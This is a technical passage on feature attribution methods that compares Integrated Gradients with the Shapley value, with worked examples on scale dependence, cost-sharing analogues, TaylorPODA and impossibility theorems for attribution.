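Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer IG's 100 to 1 split of $x_1^{100}x_2$ because the first feature has a much higher power. They appeal mainly to intuition, but we can make the argument more precise. Replace $x_1$ with 100 separate features that all have the same value:

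$$y_1y_2\cdots y_{100}\,x_2.$$

With a zero baseline, all 101 factors play the same role, so the Shapley value gives each $\tfrac{1}{101}$ of the output. The 100 copies of $x_1$ together get $\tfrac{100}{101}$, which is what IG gave $x_1$. IG in effect gives an equal share to each occurrence of a feature as a factor.

More generally, suppose a model $G$ takes several copies of a feature, and $F$ is the same model with one input feeding all the copies. By the chain rule, the derivative of $F$ with respect to that input is the sum of the derivatives of $G$ with respect to the copies, so the feature's IG score is the sum of the copies' scores. The Shapley value lacks this property. It gives $x_1$ half of $x_1^{100}x_2$, but if 100 copies replace $x_1$, they get about 99% in total.

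This matters for images, where the number of pixels is often arbitrary. If we enlarge a picture by turning each pixel into four identical ones, and the model's output stays the same, the IG scores in each block of four add up to the original pixel's score. With the Shapley value, the same enlargement can move credit from one part of the picture to another.

### Measuring a feature on another scale

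IG's split depends on how we code the features, as in the example of the box with a square base. If we record the first feature as $u = x_1^{100}$, the function becomes $u\,x_2$ and IG splits it equally between $u$ and $x_2$.

If we measure the first feature as $u = x_1^p$, its power becomes $100/p$ and IG gives it a share of $100/(100+p)$. This share is 99% for $p = 1$, 50% for $p = 100$ and 1% for $p = 10{,}000$. Changing the scale alone can produce any share between 0% and 100%.

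The synergy values and Shapley values do not change, but Taylor terms can disappear altogether. With $u = x_1^2$, the running example becomes

$$F = 3\sqrt u + \sqrt u\,x_2 + 2u\,x_2,$$

which has no Taylor series around zero because the slope of $\sqrt u$ is infinite there. IG is still defined, but its scores change:

| At $(1,1)$, zero baseline | Using $x_1$ | Using $u = x_1^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Synergies of first feature, second feature, pair | 3, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 3 |
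| Shapley value | 9/2, 3/2 | 9/2, 3/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29/6, 7/6 | 13/3, 5/3 |
| Gradient×Input | 8, 3 | 4, 3 |

The first feature's share of the interaction falls from 61% to 44%, so even which feature gets the larger share depends on the scale. Changing only the units, such as from metres to feet or Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the IG scores the same because the straight line stays straight.

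No complete method that treats interchangeable features alike can ignore both the choice of scale and the number of copies. Take $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. Written as $y_1y_2x_2$, it has three interchangeable features, so the two copies of $x_1$ must together get $\tfrac23$. Written as $u\,x_2$ with $u=x_1^2$, it has two, so $u$ must get $\tfrac12$. A method that ignored both choices would have to give $x_1$ both values. IG's attributions depend on the scale, and the Shapley value's depend on the number of copies.

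### The same choice in cost sharing

Economists faced this choice before machine learning researchers did. In a cost-sharing problem, $x_i$ is the amount agent $i$ demands, $F(x)$ is the joint cost, and the baseline is zero demand. IG corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method, and the Baseline Shapley value corresponds to the Shapley–Shubik method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite a 1999 paper by Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin, *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, which compares these two methods with a third, serial cost sharing.

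The case for Aumann–Shapley is strongest when everyone wants the same good. Suppose two farms order 1 and 3 units of water, and the cost is the cube of the total, $(x_1+x_2)^3 = 64$. Under Aumann–Shapley, both farms pay 16 per unit, or 16 and 48 in total. Under Shapley–Shubik, they pay 19 and 45, so the farm with the smaller order pays more per unit. The two orders can be added because they are in the same unit, and squaring one of them would make the total meaningless.

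If the agents want different goods, there may be no common unit for their demands. Yves Sprumont's *Ordinal Cost Sharing* (1998) is about methods whose shares stay the same under any increasing change of scale. Shapley–Shubik meets this condition because it compares each agent's full demand only with zero demand.

Sundararajan and Najmi applied another axiom from this literature, demand monotonicity, to model explanations. If the cost never falls when demand rises, an agent who demands more should not pay less. IG violates this axiom for $\min(x_1,x_2)$. At $(1,3)$ it gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1, but at $(4,3)$, where the output is 3, it gives $x_1$ nothing because $x_2$ is the smaller feature. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac32$ between the same points.

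That would be a serious flaw in a method for splitting a bill, since agents could save money by exaggerating their demands. It is less serious in an explanation, because features have no incentives and the lower score correctly reflects that $x_2$ has become the limiting feature.

### Are the network's coordinates meaningful?

A defender of IG can reply that the scale isn't arbitrary, because it is the one the network computes with. The first layer usually takes weighted sums of the inputs as it receives them, and each sum changes at a constant rate along IG's straight line. A path that is straight on another scale would generally not have this property. But somebody chose the scale when preparing the data, so the strength of the reply depends on how good that choice was.

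Pixels are a useful test. Ordinary image files don't store the amount of light directly. They store roughly its $1/2.2$ power, so we could describe the same picture by its stored values or by the light itself. With a black baseline, this makes almost no difference to IG. Changing every pixel in this way divides all the powers in a Taylor term by 2.2, which leaves $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ unchanged. The line from black to the picture is the same line, and only the speed along it differs. (Real image formats deviate slightly from an exact power law, so small differences can remain.)

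With another baseline, the path bends. Take the product of two stored pixel values, a white baseline $(1,1)$ and the input $(0,\tfrac12)$, and let the light be the square of the stored value to keep the numbers simple. The output falls by 1:

| Description of the pixels | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | −0.75, −0.25 | −0.75, −0.25 |
| Amount of light | −0.69, −0.31 | −0.75, −0.25 |

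The Shapley value is guaranteed to stay the same only when we recode each feature separately. Describing a pixel by brightness and hue instead of red, green and blue mixes three features. Treating a feature as absent then removes a different quantity, so the Shapley values can change too.

The choice of scale is a bigger problem for tables of personal data than for pixels, because an analyst may reasonably use either income or its logarithm. Suppose a credit model multiplies the logarithm of income, measured relative to a baseline of 10,000 dollars, by a second feature that goes from 0 to 1. For an income of 100,000 dollars, IG attributes 50% of the output to income if the input is the logarithm, but only 32% if the input is in dollars and the model takes the logarithm itself. An unequal split of such an interaction is hard to interpret unless the analyst can justify the scale.

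Deng and colleagues suggest that IG may favour bright pixels, and that the Shapley value may therefore suit image classification better. IG's weights for a single Taylor term do not depend on brightness, but its split of a whole synergy can. For $x_1^2x_2 + x_1x_2^2$ at $(2,1)$, the two pixels play symmetric roles, yet IG gives the brighter one $\tfrac{10}{3}$ and the darker one $\tfrac83$. For the minimum function, IG instead gives everything to the darker pixel, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

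### Three principles that leave the choice open

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging how a method allocates Taylor terms:

| Principle | Requirement | Methods that fail, according to Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low approximation error | The terms used account for nearly all of the output | Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |
| No unrelated allocation | A term goes only to features that occur in it | LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor, Occlusion-patch |
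| Complete allocation | The shares of each term add up to the whole term | Occlusion-1, Occlusion-patch, Prediction Difference |

The other six of the fourteen methods pass all three: IG, Expected Gradients, the Shapley value, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel and Deep SHAP. The last three pass only within a single layer.

We can't use the principles to choose between IG and the Shapley value, because both satisfy them. The principles allow almost any split. For example, a rule that gives all of $x_1x_2$ to $x_1$ also satisfies them, because $x_1$ occurs in the term and the shares add up to the whole term. Deng and colleagues themselves warn that a method that satisfies the principles is not necessarily ideal.

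They also checked the principles against two existing measures. They computed infidelity for small sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits. Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes after a square of the image is removed. For the image networks VGG16 and VGG19, they measured how well the highest-scoring pixels match a box drawn around the object. Methods that passed all three principles usually had lower infidelity and located objects a little better on average. This supports ruling out the methods that fail, but it doesn't favour either way of splitting an interaction. The second measure also compares the scores with where people expect the evidence to be, but a network may rely on the background.

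### Letting an objective choose the weights

*TaylorPODA* (Tang, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar postulates and adds a way to choose how to split interaction effects. A feature's independent effects must go entirely to that feature ("precision"), an interaction's effect must go only to the features involved in it ("federation"), and the scores must be complete ("zero-discrepancy"). Zero-discrepancy is weaker than requiring each term to be fully allocated, because allocating too much of one term can compensate for allocating too little of another.

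The new property, "adaptation", replaces fixed weights with adjustable ones. In the notation used here, the score is

$$a_i = f_{\{i\}}(x) + \sum_{S \ni i,\;|S|>1} \xi_{i,S}\,f_S(x), \qquad \sum_{i\in S}\xi_{i,S} = 1,$$

where each weight $\xi_{i,S}$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\xi_{i,S} = 1/|S|$ this is the Shapley value. Despite the method's name, the weights belong to whole sets and not to individual Taylor terms, so two terms with the same features but different powers are split in the same way. The finer detail plays no part in the calculation.

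Tang and colleagues choose the weights separately for each input to minimise the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP). To compute the AUP, one ranks the features by the size of their scores, reveals them from largest to smallest, and records after each step how far the expected output still is from $F(x)$. The AUP is the sum of these errors, so it is low when the features revealed first quickly recover the output.

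The AUP depends only on the ranking, so it often does not determine the split. In the running example with a zero baseline, the scores are $3 + 3\xi$ and $3 - 3\xi$, where $\xi$ is the first feature's weight. The first feature always ranks first. Revealing it gives an output of 3 and leaves an error of 3. Revealing the second feature removes the error. The AUP is therefore 3 for every permitted $\xi$, including the values that reproduce the Shapley and IG scores. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, revealing either feature alone leaves the output at zero, so both rankings give the same AUP.

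The Taylor terms in the postulates also differ from the effects in the calculation. Tang and colleagues remove features by averaging over their distribution, which gives marginal effects. In the running example with standard normal features, part of $2x_1^2x_2$ then belongs to the main effect of $x_2$, and $x_2$ receives that part in full regardless of the weights. The postulates describe the method exactly when one removes features by fixing them at a baseline.

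Computation is also a limit, because $n$ features have $2^n - n - 1$ sets of two or more, each with its own weights. Thirteen features have 8,178 such sets.

Tang and colleagues report that the method is competitive with Occlusion-1, LIME (which fits a simple linear model near the input), SHAP (a widely used implementation of Shapley values) and WeightedSHAP, which also adapts its weights. The method minimises AUP, so it should do well on that measure, and only results on other measures can show whether the adapted split is more useful.

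### Can a complete score predict what happens nearby?

Users often want to know what would happen if they changed a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies two questions of this kind. In "algorithmic recourse", a user asks whether to raise or lower a feature, for example to improve their chance of getting a loan. In "spurious feature identification", a user asks whether the output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

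They treat each question as a hypothesis test in which the user sees only the attribution score. The test's specificity is the probability of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

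Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1 without using the score. "Linear" here means only that each feature in an additive model gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. IG and the Shapley value meet this condition. So does TaylorPODA, because its weights apply to interactions, and an additive model has none.

The theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size.

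One feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and suppose the user asks about values between 0.8 and 1.2. All four functions below are zero at the baseline:

| Slope from 0 to 0.8 | Slope from 0.8 to 1.2 | IG and Shapley value | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A complete method must assign the single feature a score of $F(1) - F(0)$. The first three functions therefore get the same score, although one rises near the input, one falls and one is flat. The last function gets zero although it is rising. None of these functions contains an interaction, so no way of splitting interactions could help. Gradient×Input, which fails completeness, gives the right answer for every function.

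Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure, but even a value of zero does not guarantee that. They also prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not. It can fail for larger changes.

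Bilodeau and colleagues address the objection that worst-case models may be rare with the family $F = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear score has a different sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time if the average of $X^n$ over the baselines is between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The result also needs a condition on the average of $X$, which an average of zero satisfies. For example, if $n = 2$, the average of $X$ is zero and the average of $X^2$ is 0.75, the signs differ 31% of the time.

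The richness assumption is also open to question. If a model is known to be monotonic in a feature, a positive score for an input above the baseline rules out a decreasing effect. The score can then help with recourse, though the function may still be flat near the input.

### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the actual change in output with the change predicted from the score. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to chance.

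However, the recourse test on tabular data puts IG and SHAP at a disadvantage, because it predicts the direction of a feature's effect from whether the score exceeds a threshold. For the linear model $F = 2x$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of −1, both methods give a score of −2 because the feature's low value reduces the output, yet raising the feature would increase the output. Dividing the score by the input minus the baseline gives the correct slope of 2. The researchers centred the tabular features, so many inputs were below a baseline of zero. This problem does not arise with a baseline at each feature's minimum, and IG generally did better with that baseline. The theorem is unaffected, since it allows any test based on the score.

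Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly instead of using attribution. Suppose the slope of the output never exceeds 1 in size, and we want to know whether the output changes by at least 0.01 while a feature moves by up to 0.05. If it does, the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range, so eleven evaluations at random points in the range detect the change with a probability above 90%. By their calculation, checking ten features jointly takes about 20,000 evaluations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

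### Which question does the split answer?

A benchmark with known interactions can test whether a method finds the right synergies, but it cannot by itself show how to divide them among the features. For example, the features in $x_1^2x_2$ interact, but the formula does not determine a correct share for $x_1$. To compare IG and the Shapley value, we need a question whose correct answer does not depend on either method.

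One such question is how much more the output falls if we reduce $x_1$ by 10% than if we reduce $x_2$ by 10%. The table gives the ratio of the two drops at $(1,1)$, next to the ratio of the scores with a zero baseline:

| Function | Actual ratio | Gradient×Input | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2x_2$ | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $3x_1 + x_1x_2 + 2x_1^2x_2$ | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3 |

IG is closer than the Shapley value for the first function but farther away for the second. In the second function, both methods weight the interaction less, relative to the main effect, than the slopes at the input do. This already makes the ratio too high, and IG raises it further by giving $x_1$ more of the interaction. So using finer detail does not guarantee a better prediction, even for small changes.

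For complete removal, the Shapley value has an advantage when there are two features. Removing each feature in turn causes drops that add up to the change in output plus the pair's synergy. Complete scores add up to the change in output alone, so they must miss the two drops by a total equal to the synergy. Dividing this error equally between the features, as the Shapley value does, minimises the sum of squared errors. In the running example, that sum is 4.5 for the Shapley value and 4.7 for IG. But if these drops are all we want to know, Occlusion-1 gives them exactly.

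IG's gradual path from the baseline makes sense for quantities that can change gradually on scales we can justify, such as the amounts of water in the cost-sharing example. It makes less sense for a feature that is either present or absent, because the points in between don't correspond to anything real.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and recommend choosing one according to the application. Deng and colleagues also hold that how suitable a method is depends on the task. Bilodeau and colleagues go further and advise defining the task first, then looking for a method that solves it directly, which may not be an attribution method.
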